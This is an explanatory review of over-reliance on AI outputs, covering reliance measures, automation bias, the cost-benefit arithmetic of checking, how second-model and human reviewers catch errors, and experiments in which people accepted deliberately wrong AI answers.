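# Over-reliance on AI outputs and checking them with a second model

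## Terms and measures for reliance and review

People often use AI-written reports, code and factual answers without checking them. Over-reliance means accepting an AI output that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting one that is right. Research on both grew out of studies of aircraft automation in the 1990s. Researchers have more recently studied whether a second model can find errors that the first model made and its user missed.

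An analyst asks an AI system to summarise a company's annual accounts. The draft gives revenue as €42 million, but the accounts give €24 million. The draft reads well, and nothing in it marks the figure as doubtful. The analyst can use the draft as it stands, take the time to check it against the accounts, or pass it on for review. In a review, the model that wrote the draft is the generator, and the model or colleague who examines it is the reviewer.

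### Four outcomes

| | The user accepts it | The user rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI output is right** | Correct reliance | Under-reliance |
| **The AI output is wrong** | Over-reliance | Correct rejection |

Researchers call the goal appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how studies measure reliance, uses a definition that requires a person to tell right advice from wrong and act on that judgment.

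The share of outputs that a user accepts is easy to count but is a poor measure of over-reliance, which can be measured only by someone who knows which outputs were wrong. Suppose a system produces 100 figures, 80 right and 20 wrong, and two analysts each accept 80 of them. Ana accepts the 80 right figures and rejects the 20 wrong ones. Ben accepts figures without regard to correctness, so he accepts 64 right ones and 16 wrong ones. Their acceptance rates are identical, even though Ben let through four fifths of the errors and Ana let through none. The acceptance rate also depends on the quality of the system. If a better model gets 98 figures right, a careful user should accept 98, so the rise from 80 would not indicate carelessness.

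Agreement with the AI also doesn't prove reliance, because the analyst may have already known the revenue figure. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) accounts for this by using the answer the user gave before seeing the advice. It counts over-reliance only when the user starts with the right answer and switches to wrong advice, and under-reliance when the user keeps a wrong first answer despite right advice. It excludes cases where the first answer and the advice were both right or both wrong, because nobody can tell reliance from coincidence in those cases.

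*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two ratios that summarise the remaining cases. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that the user corrects when the advice is right. Relative self-reliance is the share of right first answers that the user keeps when the advice is wrong. Suppose a user and a system disagree 40 times, with the system right in 25 cases and the user in 15. The user switches to the system's answer in 20 of the 25 and in 9 of the 15. Relative AI reliance is 20/25, or 80%, and relative self-reliance is 6/15, or 40%. A cruder measure, the switch fraction, divides all switches by all disagreements, whether or not switching was right. Here it is 29/40, or 72.5%.

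For numerical estimates, researchers often use the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the AI's figure. Someone who guesses 100, sees the AI's figure of 200 and settles on 150 has moved half the distance, so the weight of advice is 0.5. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) treats the switch fraction and the weight of advice as measures of how much people rely on AI, and treats appropriate reliance as harder to measure.

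These measures suit laboratory experiments better than office work. The analyst never wrote down her own revenue figure, so she has no first answer to keep or abandon. Her case still fits the broad definition of over-reliance, which is accepting a wrong output.

There is also some disagreement about how to judge AI advice. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) classes the advice as better than, similar to or worse than the answer the human would have reached alone. By that standard, it can be right to accept a sales forecast that misses by 5% if the analyst's own forecast would have missed by 20%. The comparison makes sense for estimates and judgement calls, but for a revenue figure printed in the accounts, it is enough to check whether the AI's answer is correct.

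### Accepting without checking, and checking without success

Over-reliance means accepting a wrong output, regardless of how the user came to accept it. One analyst pastes the €42 million figure into a presentation without checking it. Another opens the accounts, reads the wrong year's table, sees 42 and is satisfied. Both have accepted a wrong figure, but a reminder to check could help only the first. A third analyst, who never opens the accounts but whose figure happens to be right, has not over-relied, although she was as careless as the first.

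The literature uses "overreliance" inconsistently. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), for example, uses it both for accepting answers without fact-checking and for accepting incorrect ones. In the experiment, 199 participants each answered six questions while shown a chatbot's answers, three right and three wrong, and a browser extension recorded every page they visited. The researchers could therefore distinguish participants who agreed with a wrong answer without visiting any pages from those who visited pages and still agreed, although a recorded visit doesn't prove that the participant read the page. One question asked which country has the most forest per person. The correct answer was Suriname during the experiment but became Guyana afterwards, so judging an answer wrong requires specifying a date and a source.

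Users can also stop checking too early. In *VArify*, Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026) work with a chatbot that retrieves facts from a food-science database before it answers. They say a user has to check whether the retrieved evidence supports the answer, whether the system retrieved the right evidence, and whether the database represents its sources correctly. In one of their examples, a user asks why spinach is good for gout, and the system identifies "gout" as a term to look up but misses "spinach". A user who only compares the answer with the facts on the screen may not notice the fault, because it lies in what the screen doesn't show.

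### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's suggestion despite contrary evidence, or to miss what the system fails to flag. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka developed the idea in the mid-1990s in research on automated cockpits. They and their colleagues had pilots fly scenarios in which such errors could occur, and described automated cues as a shortcut people use instead of seeking and weighing information.

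*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, defines two kinds of error. An omission error happens when people fail to notice a problem because the automated aid did not detect it. A commission error happens when people follow an automated instruction without verifying it, or despite other information that contradicts it.

Skitka's flight simulation measured both omission and commission errors. Students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched a map and a set of gauges. In one corner of the screen, an automated aid announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told the students that the gauges were always accurate but the aid was not. In six of 100 events, the aid stayed silent. A student who then failed to respond, for example by not pressing the reset button when three gauges went into the red together, made an omission error. In six other events,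 the aid recommended an action that the gauges or map contradicted, and a student who followed the recommendation made a commission error. A second group faced the same events without an aid. Skitka compared the two groups and found that the aid made students miss events. The same comparison isn't possible for commission errors, because students without an aid have no wrong recommendation to follow.

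Both kinds can occur with the analyst's draft. If she uses its figure of €42 million although the accounts on her desk show €24 million, she makes an error of commission. If the draft leaves out a lawsuit disclosed in the notes to the accounts and she fails to notice, she makes an error of omission. This second error fits poorly into the table of four outcomes because the draft contains no false statement about the lawsuit for her to accept or reject. A study that counts only accepted false statements will miss it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, makes the same distinction between a radiologist following a wrong suggestion about a mammogram and overlooking a cancer that the system failed to flag.

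Skitka's later studies gave participants the automated and non-automated information with equal prominence, to separate people who never look for other evidence from people who see it and discount it. This distinction is close to the one between not checking and checking badly. Researchers also use the term *complacency* for a lapse in monitoring. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the older studies, complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Experts show it too, and practice alone does not eliminate it.

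Automation bias is one of several ways people come to over-rely on AI. A person can also accept a wrong output because they have no contrary evidence available and no reason to suspect it.

### Forms of review

| Form | What the reviewer sees | What the reviewer can return |
|---|---|---|
| Self-review: the generator, in the same conversation | The request, the whole conversation and the output | Comments or a revised output |
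| Fresh-session review: the same model, in a new conversation | The output, sometimes with the original request | Usually comments |
| Cross-model review: a different model | The output, sometimes with the original request | Comments, a verdict or a rewritten output |
| Human review: a person | Whatever the workplace supplies, which may include the sources | Comments, a verdict or an edited output |

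*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) describes a procedure for fresh-session review. After a user and a model produce a document together, the user gives the finished text to a new session without the earlier conversation. The new session also receives a prompt to check for factual accuracy, contradictions, fitness for the intended setting, possible misreadings and missing content. The findings are then used to improve the text. Song leaves out the conversation because earlier instructions and design decisions may bias the reviewer toward the first result, and compares the practice with code review by someone who did not write the code.

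Withholding the request can hide errors, though. If the analyst asked for 2025 revenue and the draft gives the 2024 figure, labeled as 2024, a reviewer who sees only the draft cannot tell that anything is wrong. Without the accounts, any reviewer can at best notice that €42 million looks implausible or conflicts with another number in the draft.

A method's name doesn't reliably show what the reviewer was given. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, points out that his self-review and fresh-session conditions differ in two ways, because the fresh session lacks both the conversation and the request. In the paper's first version, the labels for two conditions misdescribed what the reviewer was given, and he corrected them against the experiment's code.

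The reviewer's power over the output also matters. In both of Song's experiments, the reviewer only returns a list of findings, each with a location, description, severity and suggested fix, and someone else decides what to do about them. In other systems, the reviewer accepts or rejects an answer, and the generator tries again after a rejection. The reviewer in Zhang and Shrestha's *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* (2026) has more power. It reads the question and the generator's full answer, keeps or corrects the answer, and writes the final version itself.

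A reviewer with that power can make a right answer wrong as well as correct a wrong one. Zhang and Shrestha give the example of counting the natural numbers below 1,000 that have exactly three divisors. These are the squares of the primes up to 31, so there are 11. The generator, Llama-3.1-8B, listed the primes only up to 29 and answered 10. The reviewer, Qwen3-8B, answered 11 when it worked alone. When it reviewed the generator's answer, it wrote down the correct upper limit but repeated the list that stops at 29 and answered 10. This drift towards an answer the reviewer has already seen is called anchoring, and it can affect human reviewers too.

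Human reviewers have the same range of powers. A peer reviewer comments, a manager approves or refuses, and an editor rewrites. In the double reading of mammograms, two people examine the same images. A human reviewer can also go outside the material, for example by calling the company about its revenue, which a model without access to tools or sources cannot do. But a person who reviews an AI draft can over-rely on it, just as the first user can.

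### Recall, precision and F1

Evaluating a reviewer who comments requires two scores. Recall is the share of real errors that the reviewer finds, and precision is the share of the reviewer's flags that are real errors. Suppose the analyst's draft contains 10 errors, and a reviewer raises 8 flags, of which 5 point to real errors. Recall is 5/10, or 50%, and precision is 5/8, or 62.5%. The reviewer has missed 5 errors and raised 3 false alarms, and each false alarm takes up somebody's time.

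F1 combines the two scores in their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

This reviewer's F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 2 × 0.625 × 0.5 ÷ 1.125, or about 56%. The harmonic mean stays near the lower of the two scores, so a reviewer can't do well by flagging everything. If a draft has 200 statements, 10 of them wrong, and a reviewer flags them all, recall is 100%, precision is 5%, and F1 is below 10%, while an ordinary average would be 52.5%. F1 treats precision and recall as equally important, and it counts a misspelt name the same as a wrong revenue figure. For a medical report, where a missed error may do far more harm than a false alarm, recall is probably the number to look at first.

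All three scores require a list of the real errors. Researchers often make one by seeding errors, as Song did with 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. The list can miss genuine mistakes that nobody planted, and a reviewer's flag on one of those counts as a false alarm. If 2 of the 3 false alarms in the example were such mistakes, true precision would be 7/8, or 87.5%. The way flags are matched to errors can also inflate the scores. Song's automatic matcher gives credit for the right line number alone, so a comment about something else on that line can count as a hit.

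A reviewer who rewrites the answer should be measured by the accuracy of the final version rather than by precision and recall. Whether review appears to help depends on what that accuracy is compared with. Suppose the generator alone is right 60% of the time, the reviewing model alone 80%, and the two in sequence 75%. Review then improves on the generator by 15 percentage points but is 5 points worse than using the reviewing model alone. Zhang and Shrestha argue that studies should report both comparisons.

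### Kinds of evidence

Controlled experiments on people can establish causes, because the researcher decides which AI answers are wrong and who sees them. They provide weaker evidence of how often over-reliance happens at work. In one mammography experiment that Sánchez describes, 12 of the 40 test suggestions were wrong, a far higher error rate than that of systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the readings. Tests of reviewing models with seeded errors or graded answers measure error detection precisely, but only for the models and materials tested.

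Usage records come from real work and can show whether someone opened a source or edited a draft, but they seldom contain the right answer, so they measure checking better than over-reliance. Surveys add what people believe about their own habits. Court filings and publications that went out with invented references prove that checks failed or never took place. They don't provide a failure rate, because nobody counts the errors that checks caught in time or those that remain undiscovered. A validation record is a stored account of who or what checked an output, the evidence used and the result. Such records could supply some of the missing data, provided that an auditor can tell real checks from perfunctory ones.

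## When checking pays and what a second reviewer can add

A check takes time whether or not the output contains an error. Whether it is worth doing depends on how often outputs are wrong, how many errors the check finds, and how much each error would have cost. The euro amounts and percentages in the worked examples are illustrative, not measured.

### The break-even rule

Suppose an output is wrong with probability p, a check catches an existing error with probability c, and an error that gets through causes a loss L. The check then saves p × c × L on average and costs C every time. It pays when

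p × c × L > C

so the error rate at which it breaks even is C ÷ (c × L).

Suppose a wrong report costs the analyst's firm €500, a check takes €15 of her time, and she catches 70% of errors. The break-even error rate is 15 ÷ (0.7 × 500), or about 4.3%. If 10% of reports are wrong, each check saves €35 on average, well above the €15 it costs, but if only 2% are wrong, it saves €7 and isn't worth doing. The calculation should count only the loss that catching an error avoids, so if a caught error still takes €40 to fix, the €500 becomes €460 and the break-even rate rises to 4.7%.

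A cheaper check isn't necessarily better. A glance that costs €3 and catches 10% of errors breaks even at an error rate of 6%, so at some lower error rates only the thorough check is worth its cost.

A user can apply the same reasoning to decide how much checking to do. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026), a model of AI agents that pass work along a chain, compares each level of checking with the next. An extra level is worthwhile when its added cost is less than the loss from an error multiplied by the error rate and by the added chance of catching the error. If spending another €20 on checking would raise the analyst's catch rate from 70% to 90%, the extra work breaks even at an error rate of 20%. At an error rate of 10%, only the €15 check is worthwhile.

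Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search in which each further minute finds less than the one before. If an error is present, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find it. The user should stop when another minute costs as much as it saves. With p as the error rate, that gives

V = κ × ln(p ÷ p₀), where p₀ = κ ÷ (loss − repair cost)

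and no checking at all when p is below p₀. In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes to find on average, 10 minutes to repair, and 600 minutes to deal with if it gets through, so p₀ is 5 ÷ 590, or about 0.85%. The best checking time is about 12 minutes when 10% of drafts are wrong and under a minute when 1% are. In both cases, 0.85% of drafts go out with an error. A better model therefore saves the user time without making the finished work more accurate, until its error rate falls below 0.85%. This exact result depends on the assumed search curve, and Lijo found that it fails under other curves.

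### Rational skipping and misjudged error rates

A user who skips a check at an error rate of 2% will sometimes over-rely, but the decision to skip is still sound.

Skipping a check may make sense only for the user, however. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides whether to delegate a task to AI and how hard to check the result, while the employer bears much of the loss from errors. Suppose the analyst bears only €100 of the €500 loss. Her break-even error rate is 21.4%, while the rate for her and her employer together is still 4.3%. If 10% of reports are wrong, skipping a check saves her €15 of effort and adds €7 to her expected loss, but it also adds €28 to her employer's.

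In the model, a small difference in ability can lead a worker to delegate a task without checking the result instead of doing it by hand. A more accurate AI system can make delegation more attractive to people who are poor at checking, and so lower the quality of their work. These effects can occur without bias or carelessness. Rewarding workers for checking reduces the problem if the employer can observe the checks.

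Huang and colleagues illustrate the model with one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-ray cases. The clinician matched the expert labels in 44.7% of cases alone and 39.5% with AI help, while the AI alone matched them in 36.8%. The clinician took about a third less time with the AI. Fitting the model to these results implies that the clinician caught only about 9% of the AI's errors. The example shows how to fit the model, but data from one clinician can't confirm it.

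Even a user who bears the whole loss can make the wrong decision about checking if she misjudges the error rate. Suppose the analyst has used 50 reports without checking them. Five were wrong, but she found out about only one, so she estimates the error rate at 2% and decides that checks don't pay. The true rate is 10%, and each skipped check costs her on average €20 more than it saves.

Her experience misleads her because an undetected error looks the same as a correct output. *PA-User* (2026), which simulates how users come to trust AI-generated text, allows for this by giving outputs accepted without a check less weight as evidence than checked ones. This weighting is an assumption, and real users may well count every report that caused no trouble as a success.

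Trusting the system too little usually wastes less than trusting it too much. If the true error rate is 2% and the analyst believes it is 10%, she wastes €8 per report. In Lijo's model, a user who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are can lose 33.5 minutes per draft, compared with 7 minutes for one who thinks they are ten times more common. The user who trusts too much also appears to be about 12 minutes faster, because the losses come later and often fall on someone else.

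To justify skipping checks, the analyst needs evidence from checked outputs. By a rule of thumb that Lijo uses, about 70 error-free reports in a row (3 ÷ 0.043) would give her 95% confidence that the error rate is below her break-even point, assuming the audits find every error. With her own check, which finds 70% of errors, she would need about 100 clean results.

An average error rate can also hide differences between outputs. Suppose 75 of 100 reports contain only copied figures and are wrong 1% of the time, while the other 25 contain calculations and are wrong 9% of the time. The average is 3%, below the break-even rate, so checking all 100 would lose €450. Checking only the 25 with calculations would gain about €410.

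*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates the loss caused by following an AI system too often or too seldom from the loss caused by following it on the wrong cases. It compares people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and chooses between the person's answer and the AI's. Suppose the person and the AI disagree on 10 questions, the AI is right on 6 and the person on the other 4, and the information is good enough to tell which 6. The ideal decision-maker scores 10. The person follows the AI on 7 questions and scores 7, but would have scored 9 by following it on the best 7. The person therefore lost 1 point by following the AI too often and 2 by following it on the wrong questions.

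Guo and colleagues applied this to an earlier experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI help. The participants followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this hurt their performance only slightly. Following it on the wrong questions hurt their performance far more, and a general warning to trust the AI less would probably have recovered little of that loss.

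### The value of a verdict

Some reviewers return only a verdict that an output looks right or wrong. What the user should conclude from it depends on how often outputs are wrong before review, the reviewer's recall, and its false-alarm rate (the share of correct outputs it flags).

Take 1,000 outputs, of which 5% are wrong, and a reviewer with 60% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate. It flags 30 of the 50 wrong outputs and 95 of the 950 right ones. Only 30 of its 125 flags, or 24%, are right. It passes 875 outputs, and 20 of those, or 2.3%, are still wrong. With r for recall and f for the false-alarm rate, the general formulas are

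share of flags that are right = p × r ÷ (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

share of passed outputs that are wrong = p × (1 − r) ÷ (p × (1 − r) + (1 − p) × (1 − f))

The same reviewer gives very different results at other error rates:

| Outputs wrong before review | Flags that are right | Passed outputs still wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.7% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 24% | 2.3% |
| 20% | 60% | 10% |

When errors are rare, even a modest false-alarm rate produces more false flags than true ones, because there are so many right outputs to flag. A reviewer's precision therefore falls as the generator improves, even if the reviewer gets no worse. At an error rate of 5%, for example, a user who rejects every flagged output discards 95 right ones to stop 30 wrong ones.

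A reviewer's verdict has value only if it changes what the user does. Suppose the analyst's €15 check catches 70% of errors, whether or not the reviewer flagged them. Without a reviewer, checking all 1,000 outputs prevents €17,500 of losses for €15,000, a net gain of €2,500. If she checks only the 125 flagged outputs, she prevents €10,500 of losses for €1,875, a net gain of €8,625. The reviewer is therefore worth up to €6,125, or about €6 per output.

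But checking only the flagged outputs leaves 29 errors, while checking everything leaves 15. If an error cost more than about €940, the analyst should check everything. If it cost less than about €90, even a flagged output wouldn't be worth checking. In either case she would do the same thing without the reviewer, so its verdicts would be worth nothing to her.

### Two reviewers with correlated misses

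An error gets past two reviewers only if both miss it. If their misses are independent, the probability of this is the product of their miss rates, so two reviewers that each catch half the errors would together catch 75% of them (1 − 0.5 × 0.5).

Reviewers often miss the same errors. Let ρ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 when the misses are independent and 1 when both reviewers miss exactly the same errors. If we score a miss as 1 and a catch as 0, a reviewer's misses have a standard deviation of √(m(1 − m)). The definition of correlation then gives

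chance that both miss = m₁m₂ + ρ × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

and the joint catch rate is 1 minus that. With two 50% reviewers and a correlation of 0.6, the chance that both miss is 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.25, or 40%. Together they catch 60%, only 10 points more than one reviewer alone.

If the two reviewers' misses correlate at 0.6, the second finds only a fifth of the errors the first one missed, instead of the half it would find if the misses were independent. With a loss of €500 per missed error and a cost of €15 per review, the first reviewer breaks even when 6% of outputs are wrong. Adding the second breaks even at 12% if the misses are independent and at 30% if they correlate at 0.6.

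Two reviewers' misses can be correlated even if neither knows what the other found. Suppose half of all errors are obvious and each reviewer catches 89% of them, while the other half are subtle and each reviewer catches 11%. Each reviewer catches 50% overall, but their misses correlate at about 0.6 because the subtle errors are hard for both. Seeing an earlier verdict can make this worse if the reviewer anchors on it. Zhang and Shrestha found that reviewing models anchor on the generator's answer in this way.

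A second reviewer also adds false alarms if the user acts on a flag from either reviewer. If each independently flags 10% of correct outputs, together they flag 19%. Requiring both to flag an output cuts false alarms to 1%, but if each reviewer independently catches 50% of errors, the pair then catches only 25%.

### A person who relaxes because a reviewer exists

These calculations assume that people check as carefully with a reviewer as without one. Suppose a person catches 50% of errors alone and now works after a model with 30% recall. If she keeps up her effort and her misses are independent of the model's, together they catch 65%. If she relaxes and catches only 10% of what the model leaves, the total is

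30% + 70% × 10% = 37%

which is worse than having no reviewer. To stay level with her old 50%, she has to catch at least 28.6% of the errors that the model leaves.

Correlated misses alone can't produce this result. Even if the model found only errors she would have found anyway, the two would still catch 50%, provided she accepted the model's correct flags. If a person and a reviewer together catch fewer errors in an experiment than the person caught alone, and chance can't explain the difference, the person must have checked less or worse.

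Checking less can also be rational once a model reviews the outputs first. Suppose each error costs a firm €500, and a person can catch 50% of errors for €15 per output. Her checking pays for itself only if more than 6% of outputs are wrong. If 8% are wrong, she should check them, and 4% then go out wrong. If the firm adds a model that corrects 30% of the errors before she sees them and raises no false alarms, only 5.6% of the outputs she receives are wrong. She should then stop checking, and all 5.6% go out. The cost per output, including her time, falls from €35 to €28 plus the price of the model's review. If that price is under €7, the firm saves money but more errors reach its clients, even if it added the model to reduce them.

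She may also overrate the reviewing model. Suppose 20% of outputs are wrong and she believes it catches 90% of the errors. She expects 2% of outputs to still be wrong, so she skips her own check. If the model actually catches only 30% of the errors, 14% of outputs are still wrong, and skipping her check costs €20 more per output than it saves.

### Which assumptions evidence can test

The break-even rule implies that people should check more when checking is easier and when they would lose more from an error. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested both predictions in five studies with 731 participants. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, and a simulated AI that was right about 80% of the time suggested an answer. When participants saw only the suggestion, they accepted more wrong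 answers in medium mazes than in easy ones.

The researchers then made the suggestions easier to check by highlighting the AI's proposed path, which crossed a wall whenever the answer was wrong. This reduced over-reliance in the hardest mazes but made no clear difference in the easy or medium ones, where it presumably saved less effort. A written list of the same steps was harder to follow, and participants who received it accepted more wrong answers than those who saw the highlighted path. Raising the bonus for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance. In an exploratory condition with 15 people, the part of the path beyond the wall appeared in a different colour, and nobody accepted a wrong answer.

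These results are good evidence that people respond to the effort and benefit of checking, at least in puzzles with small rewards and explanations that always expose the error. Vasconcelos and colleagues leave open whether the results hold for high-stakes decisions or open-ended generated text. The studies also kept the AI's error rate roughly constant, so they don't show whether people adjust how much they check when that rate changes.

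Lijo tested that with Claude Sonnet 5.5, which reviewed short briefs containing nine figures from company filings and could look up the figures one at a time. The prompt counted each lookup as 3 minutes and a missed error as 10 hours, so checking all nine figures broke even at an error rate of 4.5%. When the prompt gave a true error rate of 2%, the reviewer checked nothing in three quarters of cases. At 10% and above, it always checked everything. In another test, 30% of drafts contained an error, but the prompt put the rate at 3%. The reviewer made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the final briefs contained a wrong figure, compared with none when it was told the true rate. Adding an instruction to treat the stated rate as unverified didn't help. The experiment covers one model that was told how much time to assign to lookups and missed errors, so it isn't direct evidence about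 people.

Most studies lack a measure needed to calculate the catch rate. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on how people handle false chatbot answers. It distinguishes doubting an answer, trying to verify it, verifying it successfully, and relying on it, and finds that nearly all studies measure reliance while few measure the earlier steps. If an intervention reduces the number of wrong answers people accept, measuring reliance alone doesn't show whether people checked more often, checked better, or simply rejected more answers of every kind.

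Researchers can measure the correlation between two reviewers' misses by having each separately check work with the same planted errors, then counting the errors both miss. To test whether people check less carefully when there is a reviewer, researchers need to compare people's catch rates with and without one, on similar material. The error rate in ordinary work is harder to establish because it includes errors nobody has found, which an auditor can only estimate.

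The loss from an error depends on the organisation and the task, so an experiment can't provide a general figure. Lijo instead calculates how large the loss would have to be to cancel the time saved by using AI. He uses an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which management consultants worked on a problem chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI were right 84.5% of the time and took 37.7 minutes on average. Those with GPT-4 and some guidance on prompting were right 60% of the time and took 26.2 minutes. They saved 11.5 minutes per task but gave 24.5 more wrong answers per 100, so GPT-4 saved time overall only if correcting a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes.

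## Experiments on when people accept wrong AI answers

To find out how often people accept wrong AI answers, researchers usually show them answers that are wrong on purpose. They then compare these people with others who saw right answers or worked alone.

### Puzzles with a rigged assistant

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven puzzles from an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test. Each puzzle has a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents.

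The first experiment took place in a university laboratory with 359 participants. Of these, 121 worked alone and 238 had a chat window with GPT-4o beside each puzzle, which they could use or ignore. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, always with a short explanation. Participants typed in their own final answers.

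Participants who worked alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with the assistant got 71.0% right when it had the right answer and 31.5% when it had the wrong one. Both figures for the assistant group include the nearly half of puzzles on which participants never opened the chat.

When participants consulted the assistant and its answer was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time. They didn't consult it on 47.2% of the puzzles for which its answer was wrong. Counting those puzzles, they followed its wrong answer about 42% of the time (0.528 × 0.798).

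The follow rate also overstates how many answers the assistant changed, because it includes people who would have written "10 cents" anyway. The assistant's wrong answer was the one people tend to reach by themselves, and participants without AI got more than half of the puzzles wrong.

The accuracy figures can be used to estimate roughly how often participants adopted a wrong answer to a puzzle they would have solved alone. If the assistant had no effect on puzzles where participants left the chat closed, the fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% comes entirely from the 52.8% of puzzles where they opened it. Accuracy on those puzzles therefore fell by 14.3 ÷ 0.528, or about 27 points. Participants adopted about 80 of every 100 wrong answers they got from the chat, but they would have solved only about 27 of those 80 puzzles alone. All 80 are cases of over-reliance, but only about 27 would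 count under the narrower definition in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, which requires the participant's first answer to be right.

People did so poorly unaided that even an assistant that was wrong half the time raised their average score, to about 51%. On these figures, the assistant would have to be wrong on about 64% of the puzzles before it lowered their average score, assuming people kept using it in the same way. Their confidence rose from 65.3 to 77.0 on a 100-point scale, more than their accuracy did. Participants who faced more wrong answers were not measurably less confident.

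Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. Their preprint, *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, pools data from 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials across its three experiments. When participants consulted the assistant and it was wrong, they gave its answer 73.2% of the time. They rejected it and solved the puzzle 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong in the other 7.1%.

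Shaw and Nave classify the first group as surrender based only on their final answers. A participant who worked through the puzzle, made the usual mistake and then saw the assistant agree looks the same in the data as one who copied the assistant without thinking. The experiments therefore provide strong evidence that wrong answers influence people, but weaker evidence that people stop reasoning when an assistant is available.

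### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

A person who doubts an AI's answer but has no better one can decline to answer. Shaw and Nave did not measure this, but Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) did, in five experiments with 3,132 participants, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*.

The researchers asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* and the vehicle that Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Written sources rarely mention such details, so the model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always invented an answer. Participants could write "I don't know" or leave the box empty, and both counted as declining to answer.

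| Study | Money at stake | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In Study 1a, participants could send each question to the live model, which failed to respond to about 10% of requests. Study 1b repeated the experiment with recorded wrong answers to rule out those failures as an explanation. In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically and participants still almost stopped declining, so the effect doesn't depend on people choosing to ask for help.

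In Study 2 without money at stake, participants with AI gave wrong answers to about 89% of the questions, compared with 55% for those without it. About 16 percentage points of that increase came from fewer "I don't know" responses, and about 18 came from fewer right answers. Average confidence was 75.9 out of 100 with AI and 29.6 without.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the tool was almost always wrong, but the participants had no way of knowing that. Someone whose usual chatbot gets most film questions right has a reason to prefer its answer to leaving a blank. The researchers also tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three failed the question about Monica's vehicle but were often right on the others, so participants who deferred to a stronger model in the same way would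 often have given correct answers.

The loss of right answers is harder to explain as reasonable delegation, since those participants had some knowledge of their own to weigh against the AI's. The experiments don't show whether participants would stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree if the AI were usually right, in which case answering more often would mostly be an improvement.

### Money, feedback and time pressure

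In the studies with money at stake, Marcoccia and colleagues paid 10 cents for a right answer, deducted 10 cents for a wrong one and paid nothing for "I don't know", so answering made money on average only if the answer was more likely to be right than wrong. In Study 2, participants with AI were right on 17% of the questions and wrong on about 81%, which works out to a loss of about 6 cents per question. Those without AI lost about 1 cent per question, and anyone who answered "I don't know" to all six questions would have lost nothing.

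The payments made people more careful with the AI. They consulted it on 4.93 of the six questions instead of 5.44, and their share of right answers rose from 10% to 17%, but they declined to answer hardly more often. The researchers suspected that participants had forgotten the payment rule, so in Study 3 they repeated it with every question. They also dropped the confidence ratings, which might have encouraged guessing. Participants with AI then declined 8% of the time with money at stake and 2% without, still far less often than participants without AI.

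In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, with 450 people online, one group earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had solved it. The control group received neither these rewards nor the feedback.

| | Control | Money and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice rejected, when consulted | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Right advice followed, when consulted | 87.6% | 92.2% |
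| Puzzles solved, assistant wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Puzzles solved, assistant right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Puzzles solved without AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |

Participants who received money and feedback rejected wrong advice about twice as often and followed right advice slightly more. They had become better at telling right advice from wrong, since general distrust would have made them follow less of both. Vasconcelos and colleagues also found that a larger bonus reduced over-reliance in their maze experiments.

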